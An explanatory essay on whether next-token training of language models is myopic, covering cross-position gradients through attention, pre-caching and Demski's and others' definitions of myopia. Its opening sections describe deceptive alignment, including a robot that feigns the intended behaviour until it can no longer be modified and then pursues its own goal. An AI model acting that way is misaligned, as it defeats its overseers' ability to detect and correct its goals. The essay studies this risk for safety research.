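# Is next-token training myopic? Gradient flow between positions and the definition of myopia

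## Next-token training and why its myopia matters

Developers first train a large language model, a program that continues text, on next-token prediction. Given the start of a text, the model must assign a probability to each possible next piece, or token. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, researchers call a system myopic if it considers only the immediate results of its actions. They disagree about whether next-token training produces such a system, though it seems like an obvious way to do so because it scores each prediction only against the next token. The disagreement is partly about how the usual kind of language model works internally and partly about what "myopic" should mean.

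### How a model learns to predict the next token

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has six positions. A position is one place in the sequence together with the computation the model does there. At position 1 the model has "The" and must predict "Eiffel". At position 3 it has "The Eiffel Tower" and must predict "is", and at position 5 it must predict "Paris". Position 6 has nothing to predict unless the text continues, so the six tokens give five predictions.

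*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for such models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each revise it. The vector at a position after a given layer is called the hidden state there. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The research models trained for *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) had vectors of 512 to 1,600 numbers and between 8 and 48 layers.

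*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes a layer as first reading and then computing. In the reading step, attention gives each position a weighted mixture of information from the hidden states at other positions, with weights that depend on what those hidden states contain. A feedforward block then computes on that one position's vector. Without attention, the model could hardly predict "Paris", because the token at position 5 is "in", which thousands of words might follow. The model can narrow these down only because position 5 can read the hidden states at "Eiffel" and "Tower".

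Attention in these models is causal, meaning that a position can attend to itself and earlier positions but not later ones. Lecture notes from the University of Washington explain that next-word prediction would otherwise be trivial. If position 3 could attend to position 4, the model could predict the next word, "is", by copying it.

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what each layer does to a vector. The models that Monea and colleagues trained have between 53 million and about 1.7 billion weights. Every position uses the same weights. The computations at positions 3 and 5 differ because different hidden states go into them.

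To improve the weights, developers need a measure of how badly the model predicted. At position $i$ they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$\ell_i = -\log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

A confident and correct prediction costs almost nothing, while a prediction that gave the true token little chance costs a great deal. Adding these errors over the sequence gives the summed per-token loss, which is the training objective. (Many researchers divide the sum by the number of predictions. That changes the scale of the loss for a given sequence, but not which weights make it smallest.) With some invented probabilities, the example works out like this:

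| Position | Text the model can read | True next token | Probability it gave | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | Eiffel | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 2 | The Eiffel | Tower | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | The Eiffel Tower | is | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 4 | The Eiffel Tower is | in | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 5 | The Eiffel Tower is in | Paris | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The total is about 10.7. The 1.20 at position 3 depends only on the probability of "is", so it is the same whether the sentence ends with "in Paris" or "in a cornfield".

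The readable text in the table is always the true sentence, whatever the model guessed. Suppose that after "The Eiffel Tower" the model gives its highest probability to "was". Position 4 still holds "is", and the model goes on to predict what follows "The Eiffel Tower is". This practice is called teacher forcing. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, give the rule as ignoring what the model predicted and always supplying the correct history. Teacher forcing speeds up training because no position has to wait for another position's guess, so the model can process the whole text at once. It also keeps the model's guesses out of the text during training, whereas in ordinary use the software appends the model's chosen token to the text and everything afterwards builds on it.

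Training then consists of changing the weights so that the loss falls, by a procedure called gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. If adding 0.001 to some weight would lower the loss by 0.002, its entry is −2, and the update increases that weight a little. Writing $\theta$ for all the weights and $\eta$ for a small step size, each update is

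$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the summed loss. Monea and colleagues made one such update for roughly every 400,000 tokens and trained each model on 20 billion tokens by default, which comes to about 50,000 updates.

Computing millions of rates of change one at a time would take far too long, so backpropagation computes them all in a single sweep. It starts from the loss and works backwards through the operations that produced it, multiplying the local rates of change as it goes (the chain rule of calculus). The sweep reaches every operation that contributed to the loss, however early it came in the calculation.

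### Why alignment researchers wanted myopia

The word "myopia" entered the alignment discussion in the summer of 2019 through work on corrigibility, which is roughly a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) looked for a property that training could produce fairly easily, that an overseer could verify by inspecting a model's workings, and that would make any well-performing model safe. One candidate was myopia. Hubinger described a myopic agent as considering only "how best to answer the single question that you give to it", with no regard to long-term consequences.

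Such an agent was attractive because it might have no use for deceptive alignment, a danger that Hubinger and colleagues had described two months earlier in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A deceptively aligned model has a different goal from the one its developers are training for, and it has worked out that they will modify it if it performs poorly. It therefore performs as they want until the threat of modification has passed, and then pursues its own goal.

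*Risks from Learned Optimization* illustrates the incentive with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The developers want the robot to go to corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B. It will run the course five times, and the developers can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, they modify it to go to A from then on, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that knows this and wants to reach B in as many of the five runs as possible will therefore go to A until the developers can no longer modify it.

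The calculation depends on the robot caring about runs other than the present one. Otherwise it would head straight for B, and its developers would see the fault and correct it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore include this among three conditions for deceptive alignment. First, the model's objective must extend across updates to its weights. Second, it must have some model of the objective it is being selected for. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. The last two conditions may be hard to prevent, because developers would have to keep a capable model ignorant of its situation or convince it that training will never end. Myopia would remove the first, because a myopic agent has nothing to gain from cooperating now in order to defect later.

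Hubinger suggested building a myopic agent with a stop-gradient, an analogy he credited to Scott Garrabrant. In machine-learning code, a stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the gradient from flowing back through it, so training cannot adjust whatever produced the value. Hubinger applied the term to an agent that searches for good actions using an internal model of the world. The stop-gradient marks off a part of that model which the search does not try to influence. Hubinger thought that such one-way restrictions might be fairly common. For example, when the beliefs of an agent with preferences about the world don't match the facts, it revises its beliefs rather than changing the facts, even though either would remove the mismatch. For a myopic agent, the restriction would cover everything beyond the current question.

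Myopia was also attractive for training by imitation. In the discussion under the post, Hubinger considered a model trained to approximate a human who can consult that same model. A far-sighted model could make its future predictions easier by returning a blank answer whenever the human consulted it, since it would then have to predict only an unaided human. Its predictions would be accurate, but the human and model together would be rather incompetent. A myopic model would match the human as closely as it could each time, and the pair would probably be far more capable.

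Neither use made myopia sufficient for safety. Hubinger wanted to combine it with a task that was safe to perform well and with adversarial training against other kinds of misplaced goal. He conceded that without some guarantee, a competitive model might only pretend to be myopic. In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that a short horizon is not harmless in itself, because a system that cared only about the next second would use up the world's resources in half a second if that helped. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) added that an agent unsure whether it is in training or deployed might deceive even from myopic motives, because the expected benefit of deceiving can exceed the expected loss. These objections weaken the case for myopia as a complete safeguard, but it remains a plausible way to make one serious failure less likely.

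### Two descriptions of the same training

Hubinger's myopia was a property of a finished agent. A familiar training method that pushed models towards it would be convenient, and training them to predict seemed to be one. In September 2019 Demski argued in *Partial Agency* that people who train a predictor judge it on one instance at a time. Suppose a neural network could answer one question slightly less accurately in a way that tampered with the next question and made it easier. The gradient from the easier question would strengthen whichever parts of the network exploited its easiness. It would not specially strengthen the parts that had done the tampering, and the gradient from the first question would weaken them for the lost accuracy. Demski allowed that tampering might still arise if the same parts happened to do both jobs, but thought this situation fragile. Demski contrasted prediction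 with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions and training explicitly tracks how much an action helps later.

The following month Demski called sequential prediction myopic outright, because the goal is to predict each next item accurately and not to get the most accuracy overall. The table above fits this description, since each row has its own answer and its own loss, and no row contains an entry for helping another. For much the same reason, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call it reasonable to expect that the hidden states at a position would hold only information relevant to the next token. They then investigate why trained models often compute much more.

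*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post of July 2023 on the forum LessWrong, takes up myopia for the same reason that Hubinger did, as a possible answer to deceptive alignment, and denies that transformer training is myopic about accuracy. It concedes that next-token accuracy is nominally a myopic objective. But gradients flow through attention, so training also adjusts the computation at each position for its usefulness to later positions, and the post concludes that the objective favours accuracy over the entire sequence. A model, on this account, "can and will implicitly sacrifice next-token prediction accuracy" for the sake of accuracy further along. (The post adds that even a myopic training goal would not guarantee a myopic model, since what a model learns may differ from what its training was meant to teach.)

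According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a model processing "The Eiffel Tower" immediately begins to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next token is almost certainly "is" and the location doesn't help predict it. On Demski's description, training optimizes the computation at "Tower" only to predict "is". On the 2023 post's description, training also optimizes that computation to produce something position 5 can use to predict "Paris", and will slightly reduce accuracy on "is" if the gain on "Paris" is large enough.

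## How a later token's loss reaches earlier computation

Calculus shows that the error on "Paris" adjusts the computation at "Tower". This is easy to miss because every position uses the same weights. Changing a weight changes the computation at every position, so the ordinary gradient doesn't show which position's computation a given loss was acting on. Wu and colleagues separate the effects by supposing, for the derivation, that each position has its own copy of the weights.

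### One copy of the weights for each position

Write $\theta_i$ for the copy at position $i$. The loss there depends only on $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_i$, because a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), a derivation of backpropagation in transformers, describes the same one-way structure in the running model, where appending a token adds a row to the table of attention weights and leaves the existing rows unchanged. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, the loss on "is" depends on copies 1 to 3, so changing copy 4 cannot affect it.

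The total loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_j)$$

To find how the total responds to one copy, differentiate with respect to $\theta_i$. Losses before position $i$ do not contain $\theta_i$ and drop out, which leaves

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

For the copy at "Tower" this sum has three terms, which come from the losses on "is", "in" and "Paris".

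Now tie the copies together again by setting them all equal to a single $\theta$. A small change in $\theta$ moves every copy by the same amount, and by the chain rule its effect on the loss is the sum of the effects of moving each copy alone:

$$\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big|_{\theta_1=\dots=\theta_n=\theta}$$

Laid out as a table, with a row for each copy of the weights and a column for each loss, the terms fill a triangle:

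| Copy of the weights at | Loss on "Eiffel" | Loss on "Tower" | Loss on "is" | Loss on "in" | Loss on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (The) | own | cross | cross | cross | cross |
| 2 (Eiffel) | 0 | own | cross | cross | cross |
| 3 (Tower) | 0 | 0 | own | cross | cross |
| 4 (is) | 0 | 0 | 0 | own | cross |
| 5 (in) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | own |

The five diagonal terms are the gradients from each position's loss to that position's own computation. The ten terms marked "cross" make up the cross-position gradient. Demski's account of sequential prediction covers only the diagonal terms. Monea and colleagues arrive at the same double sum. They call the diagonal part "prediction" and the cross-position part "state", because the latter trains each position to store information that later positions can use.

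Cross-position terms outnumber diagonal terms in all but very short documents. A document that fills the 4,096-token context used in Monea and colleagues' experiments has 4,095 diagonal terms and about 8.4 million cross-position terms. The count is a poor guide to the combined size of the cross-position terms, because many of them may be close to zero.

For a single text, each gradient term shows how the computation at "Tower" should have differed given that "Paris" came later, which the model can't know when it processes "Tower". Wu and colleagues therefore define the losses as averages over the data. Some texts about the Eiffel Tower go on to give its location and others its height or builder, and the averaged gradient favours whatever preparation helps with later predictions often enough. A commenter under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* compares the result to speculative execution,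 in which a processor computes results it may not need.

### The route through attention

An error can travel backwards from position 5 to position 3 only through operations that used position 3's results on the way to position 5's prediction. In a transformer those operations are attention. At each layer, an attention head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Leaving out the adjustment for word order that Monea and colleagues include, the head's output at position $j$ is

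$$o_j=\sum_{i\le j}a_{ji}\,v_i,\qquad a_{ji}=\frac{\exp(q_j\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m\le j}\exp(q_j\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

where $d_h$ is the number of entries in a key. The value $v_i$ is the content that position $i$ offers. Its key $k_i$, compared with the query of the position doing the reading, determines how much weight that content gets. Differentiating gives a route back through each:

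$$\frac{\partial o_j}{\partial v_i}=a_{ji}\,I,\qquad \frac{\partial o_j}{\partial k_i}=\frac{a_{ji}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,(v_i-o_j)\,q_j^{\top}$$

The loss on "Paris" adjusts the value at "Tower", which changes the information position 5 receives from it. The loss also adjusts the key at "Tower", which changes how strongly position 5 attends to it. The adjustment to the key is large when the value at "Tower" differs a lot from the weighted average of values that position 5 already receives. Both expressions contain the attention weight $a_{ji}$, so a head that puts almost no weight on "Tower" carries almost no gradient back to it.

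The gradient passes from the key and value into the hidden state at "Tower", then down through the layers that produced it. Attention in each layer takes as input the hidden states from the layer below, so no later position uses the final layer's output. The final feedforward block at "Tower" therefore receives gradient only from the loss on "is".

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, traced this path in trained models. They took prompts such as "Obama grew up in", set a new target answer such as "Paris", and backpropagated the loss on that one prediction. With no loss at the earlier positions, any signal that turned up there had to be cross-position gradient. The gradient for a weight matrix $W$ is a sum over positions,

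$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^{\top}\delta_i$$

in which $x_i$ is the input to the matrix at position $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the error signal arriving at its output there. Each position can add at most one to the rank of this sum, which is the number of independent directions it contains. Over 100 prompts, in GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time in every layer but the last. That can happen only if some signal reaches every position. In the last feedforward layer the rank was 1.

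The signal was very uneven, though. In the largest GPT-2 model, Katz and colleagues found it concentrated in the early layers at the tokens naming the subject, and about a quarter to halfway up the layers at the final token. It was close to zero at most other tokens. Because these were single edits to finished models, they are better evidence of where the signal goes than of how strong it is in ordinary training.

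The path can also pass through positions in between. Position 4 may read something from "Tower" and store it, and position 5 may then read it from position 4. Wu and colleagues write the full dependence as a sum over all such routes. If $h_p$ stands for all the hidden states at position $p$, then for $i<j$

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j=\sum_{i=p_1<\dots<p_m<j}\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_{p_m}}\,\frac{\partial h_{p_m}}{\partial h_{p_{m-1}}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{p_2}}{\partial h_{p_1}}\,\frac{\partial h_{p_1}}{\partial \theta_i}$$

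where each factor counts only the direct effect of one position on another. Every position between $i$ and $j$ is either on a given route or not, so there are $2^{j-i-1}$ routes: two from position 3 to position 5 and eight from position 1 to position 5. Some of them contribute nothing in a shallow model, because every hop uses up at least one layer of attention.

The matrices that turn the hidden state at "Tower" into a key and a value could be assigned to "Tower" or to the position that attends to it, and the choice matters when people later try to cut these routes. Wu and colleagues assign them to the attending position, so their gradient from the loss on "Paris" is part of that loss's diagonal term. Assigning them to "Tower" would move that part of the gradient off the diagonal without changing the total.

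### Why distance does not block it

The path need not fade with distance. In the LessWrong dialogue *Goal-oriented cognition in a single forward pass*, habryka and dxu discuss whether language models learn to reason over whole texts or only one token at a time. habryka originally suggested that distance does limit the path, so that in a model with $N$ layers, a position could use the computation at a token $M$ steps back only up to layer $N-M$. In a 48-layer model, a position could then use only the first eight layers at a token 40 steps back, and none at a token 50 steps back.

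A commenter objected that attention operates on a set of positions and has no built-in order, so a token 5,000 steps back is as available as one 5 steps back. At any layer, the last position can read what the layer below produced at every earlier position. habryka agreed and replaced the passage. The original claim would be right for a network in which each position could read only its immediate neighbour, because reaching $M$ steps back would then take $M$ layers. With attention it takes one. A chain of reads in which each depends on the one before does use up layers, but it uses the same number whether the tokens are close together or far apart.

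A trained model may give distant tokens little weight even when it can read them, and some architectures stop a position from reading beyond a fixed window. Monea and colleagues measured how such a window affects gradients. At a given position, they divided the size of the gradient from the loss $k$ tokens ahead by the size of the gradient from that position's own loss, for $k$ up to 512, and averaged over 8,000 examples. One of their models gave every token an input slot and a prediction slot, and let later positions read an input slot only within 64 tokens. Past 64 tokens, the gradient from later losses into the input slots collapsed, since it could arrive only through an intermediate position.

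One place the gradient path stops is the edge of a document, at least when developers prevent attention from crossing it, as Monea and colleagues did when they packed several documents into one sequence. Demski's argument about a network tampering with its next question applies to separate training texts, because no gradient connects the tampering in one text to the easier question in the other.

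The gradient also doesn't pass through the model's own predictions. As habryka points out in the replacement passage, teacher forcing means that no gradient can reflect how a predicted token affects later predictions. The loss on "Paris" can adjust the hidden states at "Tower" that position 5 reads, but it doesn't train the model to choose the word after "Tower" to make later words easier to predict.

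### A two-position example

A model with a single weight is enough to show the whole calculation. Call the copies of the weight $t_1$ and $t_2$. Position 1 has the hidden state $t_1$ and outputs it as its prediction. Position 2 reads that hidden state, adds its own $t_2$, and predicts $t_1+t_2$. The right answers are 1 and 4, and each loss is half the squared error:

$$\ell_1=\tfrac12(t_1-1)^2,\qquad \ell_2=\tfrac12(t_1+t_2-4)^2$$

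Suppose the weight is currently 1. Position 1 predicts 1, which is exactly right, so its loss is 0 and so is the gradient of that loss. Position 2 predicts 2, which is too low by 2. Raising either copy would help it equally, so its loss has a gradient of −2 on each:

| Copy | From position 1's loss | From position 2's loss |
|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 0 | −2 |
| $t_2$ | 0 | −2 |

The gradients sum to −4 for the tied weight. Differentiating the loss with respect to a single weight $t$ gives the same total, since the loss is $\frac12(t-1)^2+\frac12(2t-4)^2$ and its derivative at $t=1$ is $0+2\times(-2)=-4$. The cross-position gradient is the −2 at the top right. If a stop-gradient blocks it, position 2 still reads the same hidden state and makes the same prediction, but the tied gradient is only −2.

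The −2 on $t_1$ is a small example of the sacrifice that *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes. Position 1's own loss is already at its minimum of 0, but a gradient step of size 0.1, with the copies kept separate, still raises $t_1$ from 1 to 1.2. The step increases position 1's loss to 0.02 and reduces position 2's from 2 to 1.28.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In the example, position 1 can help position 2 only by making its own prediction worse. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, and the same computation may help both predictions. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish two explanations for why a hidden state contains information that later positions use. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even though it does not help the current prediction. Breadcrumbs are features that the model computes for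 the current prediction and that also turn out to help later ones.

Breadcrumbs and pre-caching could both occur at "Tower". To predict "is" rather than "are", the model has to represent that "The Eiffel Tower" is singular. That information is a breadcrumb if a later position uses it to choose between "it" and "they". The tower's city helps little in predicting "is", so a model that retrieves the city at "Tower" because of the loss on "Paris" is pre-caching.

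Wu and colleagues identify the cross-position terms as the training signal that encourages pre-caching. But the presence of these terms doesn't establish how much pre-caching occurs. The gradient from "Paris" into "Tower" may push in the same direction as the gradient from "is", in which case the model would have learned much the same features anyway. Even where the two directions differ, a hidden state with spare capacity can hold what both predictions need.

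Caspar Oesterheld illustrates this last condition in a comment under *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. He describes a model with a shared component $f$ that interprets an input, a component $g_1$ that uses the interpretation to predict one item, and a component $g_2$ that uses the same interpretation, together with the true first item, to predict the next. Training adjusts $g_1$ on the first loss alone and $g_2$ on the second alone, but it adjusts $f$ on both. If $f$ or its output must be small, training will sacrifice some of the model's accuracy on one item for a larger gain on the other. When the first item is easy, most of the capacity of $f$ will go to the second. A transformer is divided in much the same way. The lower layers at "Tower" correspond to $f$, and the final feedforward block there corresponds to $g_1$. The claim that language models sacrifice next-token accuracy therefore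 depends on limited capacity, and the gradient path alone does not establish it.

### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradient

Blocking the cross-position gradient does not stop later losses from changing earlier computation, because the weights are still the same everywhere. In the two-position example with the −2 on $t_1$ removed, the tied weight still moves from 1 to 1.2 after a step of size 0.1. Position 1 uses that weight, so its prediction moves too:

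| After one step of size 0.1 | Position 1's prediction | Position 1's loss |
|---|---|---|
| One shared weight, full gradient | 1.4 | 0.08 |
| One shared weight, cross-position gradient removed | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| Separate copies, full gradient | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| Separate copies, cross-position gradient removed | 1.0 | 0 |

Position 2's error affects position 1 in every row except the last. Rofin and colleagues call influence through shared weights circuit sharing. Suppose some captions in the training data read "Eiffel Tower Paris". The city is the next token after "Tower" in those captions, so the diagonal gradient is enough to teach the model to look it up there. When the same weights run on "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the lookup may happen at "Tower" again, where it doesn't help predict "is" but is available to position 5. Finding the city in that hidden state would therefore not show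 by itself that the model had learned to prepare for later tokens.

To tell the sources apart, Rofin and colleagues pick one hidden state, at position $i$ after layer $k$, and ask which parts of the gradient pass through it. Write $\ell_j^{\text{sg}}$ for the loss at position $j$ when a stop-gradient sits on that hidden state. The loss has the same value as before, but its gradient lacks every route through the chosen point, so subtracting one gradient from the other isolates those routes. With $\theta$ as the shared weights, the split is

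$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{direct}&=\nabla_\theta \ell_i-\nabla_\theta \ell_i^{\text{sg}}\\
\text{pre-cached}&=\sum_{j\ne i}\left(\nabla_\theta \ell_j-\nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\text{sg}}\right)\\
\text{shared}&=\sum_{j}\nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\text{sg}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The direct part of the gradient reaches the hidden state from the loss at its own position, and the pre-cached part reaches it from later losses. Earlier losses drop out of the second sum because they don't depend on the hidden state. The shared part is all the gradient that bypasses the hidden state but still changes the weights that produce it. Adding the three lines cancels the stop-gradient terms and gives the full gradient.

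For position 1's hidden state in the example, the direct part is 0. The gradient of position 2's loss on the tied weight is −4, or −2 with the stop-gradient, so the pre-cached part is the difference, −2. The remaining −2 is shared. For position 2's final hidden state, the direct part is −4 and the other two are 0, because the loss's entire gradient on the weight passes through that state, including the part that goes through position 1.

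The split therefore divides the gradient differently from the triangular table. The direct part for one hidden state can include cross-position gradient into the positions it read from. The shared part for "Tower" includes the effect of "Paris" on position 4 through routes that avoid "Tower". It also includes the diagonal terms of other positions. So the size of the shared part alone does not measure what would survive if one blocked all gradient through attention.

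With that caution, the split has been informative about a small transformer that Rofin and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found that such models represent the state of the board, including squares that make no difference to which moves are legal next. Rofin and colleagues trained the model once and fitted linear probes, which are simple readouts of each square from the hidden states. They then repeated the training run exactly and added up how far each part of the gradient had moved the hidden states towards the representation that the probes read. These are their 95% confidence intervals, where a positive number means that the component helped to build the representation:

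| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part has no clear effect, as expected. The pre-cached part helps, but the shared part appears to help more, which makes it hard to attribute every feature without an immediate use to pre-caching. The figures come from a single trained model and 16 central squares, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to other models.

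Circuit sharing can only spread a feature that some position's loss has already taught the model. Rofin and colleagues designed a task that requires more than this. The model sees ten random tokens and must then produce tokens that most often followed "A" among them. In a two-layer solution, the first layer marks each position whose previous token was "A", and the second layer finds the marked positions and counts the tokens there. Because the first ten tokens are random, the mark cannot help predict them, so the signal for learning to make it has to come back through attention from the later predictions. The two-layer models that Rofin and colleagues trained without that signal failed to learn the task, whether or not the two halves of the sequence shared weights.

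## Definitions based on what each prediction is scored on

Whether the gradient from "Paris" into "Tower" makes training non-myopic depends on the definition of myopia. Some definitions are based on which errors count against a given decision. Next-token training is myopic under some of these and non-myopic under others, mostly because they differ in what they treat as the decision. The prediction at "Tower" affects one loss, but the computation behind it can affect several.

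### Demski's weights

In October 2019, a month after *Partial Agency*, Demski proposed a definition for any system that makes a series of decisions and receives a series of rewards. Each decision $n$ has a weight $f_n(i)$ for each reward $i$, which is how much decision $n$ is supposed to value that reward. For a language model we can treat each reward as a loss with the sign reversed, so decision $n$ should minimize

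$$\sum_i f_n(i)\,\ell_i$$

Demski calls the objective myopic if $f_n(i)$, the weight on reward $i$ when optimizing decision $n$, cannot be written as a function of $i$ alone. Different decisions are then optimized for different weighted totals of reward, rather than one shared total, and may work against each other. The extreme case is "absolute" myopia, in which $f_n(i)$ is 1 for $i=n$ and 0 otherwise, so each decision is optimized only for its own reward.

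Suppose an agent can give up one unit of reward each day to gain three units the next day. If it weights all rewards equally in every decision, it accepts each time. An absolutely myopic agent refuses each time and ends up with much less reward overall, although no refusal is a mistake by the agent's own weights.

An objective can have a short horizon without being myopic in this sense. An agent that discounts rewards exponentially has weights $f_n(i)=c^{\,i-n}$ for some $c$ below 1. Multiplying all of one decision's weights by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best, and multiplying these by $c^n$ leaves $c^i$, which is the same for every $n$. So even an agent with $c=0.01$, which gives almost no weight to rewards two steps ahead, agrees with its later self about every trade-off.

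Demski also separates looking ahead from remembering. A myopic agent can have a memory, so the fact that position 5 reads the hidden state at "Tower" doesn't count against myopia. What matters is whether training shaped that hidden state for position 5's benefit. (Demski regarded the definition as provisional, and later described all definitions of myopia so far, including this one, as probably too hasty.)

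### Outputs and computations

Let decision $n$ be the output at position $n$, which is the model's list of probabilities for the next token. With teacher forcing, later positions read the true text whatever this output was. If the model raises its probability for "is" from 0.30 to 0.40, the loss at position 3 falls from 1.20 to 0.92 and the other four losses stay the same. Writing $q_n$ for the output,

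$$\arg\min_{q_n}\sum_i \ell_i=\arg\min_{q_n}\ell_n$$

The absolutely myopic objective and the summed objective favour the same output because they differ only in how they weight the other losses, which this output cannot change. Demski's description of sequential prediction as myopic fits this reading.

Now let decision $n$ be the computation at position $n$, with its own copy of the weights as in the gradient derivation. Later losses depend on this decision, and the summed objective gives each of them a weight of 1, however far ahead it is. Since $f_n(i)=1$ is a function of $i$ alone, the objective is not myopic, and it can favour a different computation than the absolutely myopic objective would.

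In the earlier two-position example, position 1 predicts $t_1$ and has a target of 1, while position 2 predicts $t_1+t_2$ and has a target of 4. With $t_2$ fixed at 1, position 1's own loss is smallest at $t_1=1$, where the total loss is 2. The total loss is smallest at $t_1=2$, where each prediction is off by 1, for a total of 1. The two minima differ only because $t_2$ is fixed. If $t_2$ can rise to 3, then $t_1=1$ makes both predictions correct.

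Demski pointed out that the weights do not rule out one kind of manipulation. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause a run on the bank and so come true. Absolute myopia allows this because the forecaster is rewarded for the same decision that caused the run. Hubinger agreed in a reply that absolute myopia was insufficient for preventing deceptive alignment, and asked for a stricter condition, that the objective depend on the agent's output and not on the output's effects. The next comment objected that any goal about the world can be turned into a goal about outputs by scoring each output on its expected effects. Hubinger answered that the score must not involve the consequences at all.

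### Three senses of myopia

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* treats this last property as one of three senses of "myopia" and judges separately whether each applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict existing text.

A model has cognitive myopia if it does not think about the future at all. Pretraining does not favour cognitive myopia, because to predict a strong chess player's next move, a model may need to work out how the opponent will reply several moves later. This reason for thinking ahead does not depend on attention between positions or on the sum of losses, so it would remain if developers scored the model on a single move per game.

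A model has value myopia if its only goal is to make its next prediction accurate. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses a similar property, "time-limited myopia". According to the 2023 post, pretraining does not favour value myopia either, because it also adjusts earlier computation to reduce later losses. On this view, we should expect a model to work on an upcoming hard problem throughout the predictions before it.

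Consequence-blindness means choosing outputs without regard to their effects on the future. Pretraining on human-written text favours myopia in this sense. The text existed before the model predicted any of it, so the best prediction depends only on how likely each token is to come next. Training doesn't reward a prediction for making later text easier to predict.

The verdicts on value myopia and consequence-blindness are compatible because value myopia is about a model's computations and consequence-blindness is about its outputs. But the terms can be confusing. One commenter under the post said that people who discuss this kind of myopia are usually asking whether a model would write unlikely tokens to make the following text more predictable, and thought that the training is myopic in that sense.

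Consequence-blindness is also the sense most clearly relevant to safety. A model that ignores the effects of its outputs has no instrumental reason to gather resources, resist being shut down or pretend to be aligned. But its behaviour may still be harmful. It could in principle pursue any of these aims for its own sake, and it will predict power-seeking actions when it predicts what a power-seeking person does. The argument also assumes that the model's outputs did not influence the training text, which is not entirely true once developers train on text that models wrote.

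### Which parts of a model are myopic

Oesterheld's model with a shared component $f$ and two predictors, $g_1$ and $g_2$, also shows how one model can contain parts that are myopic in different senses. Call $f$ the encoder, and write $y=f(x)$ for its interpretation of the input $x$. With $z_1$ and $z_2$ as the true items, the two losses are

$$\ell_1=\ell\big(z_1,\;g_1(f(x))\big),\qquad \ell_2=\ell\big(z_2,\;g_2(f(x),z_1)\big)$$

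Training adjusts $g_1$ only on $\ell_1$, $g_2$ only on $\ell_2$, and $f$ on both.

Suppose $x$ is a whole number, $z_1$ is the $x$-th Fibonacci number and $z_2$ is the next one. Suppose also that $g_1$ is large enough to compute Fibonacci numbers but $g_2$ is not. For $x=10$, the right answers are 55 and 89. If $g_2$ also had the preceding number, 34, it would only need to add 34 to 55. To help $g_2$, $g_1$ could encode 34 in distant decimal places by answering 55.0000000000034.

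Training won't produce this trick. The predictor $g_2$ receives the true value 55, so the hidden digits never reach it. Even if developers fed it the output of $g_1$ instead, the loss on $z_2$ would not adjust $g_1$. The loss on $z_1$ would, and it would penalize the extra digits for making the answer less accurate. Training therefore pushes $g_1$ towards value myopia.

If the encoder has the capacity, it can compute 34 and put it in the internal representation $y$, where $g_2$ can read it. The loss on $z_2$ trains the encoder to do this, whereas $g_1$ was not trained to help $g_2$ through its answer. A transformer's hidden states can carry information in the same way as $y$.

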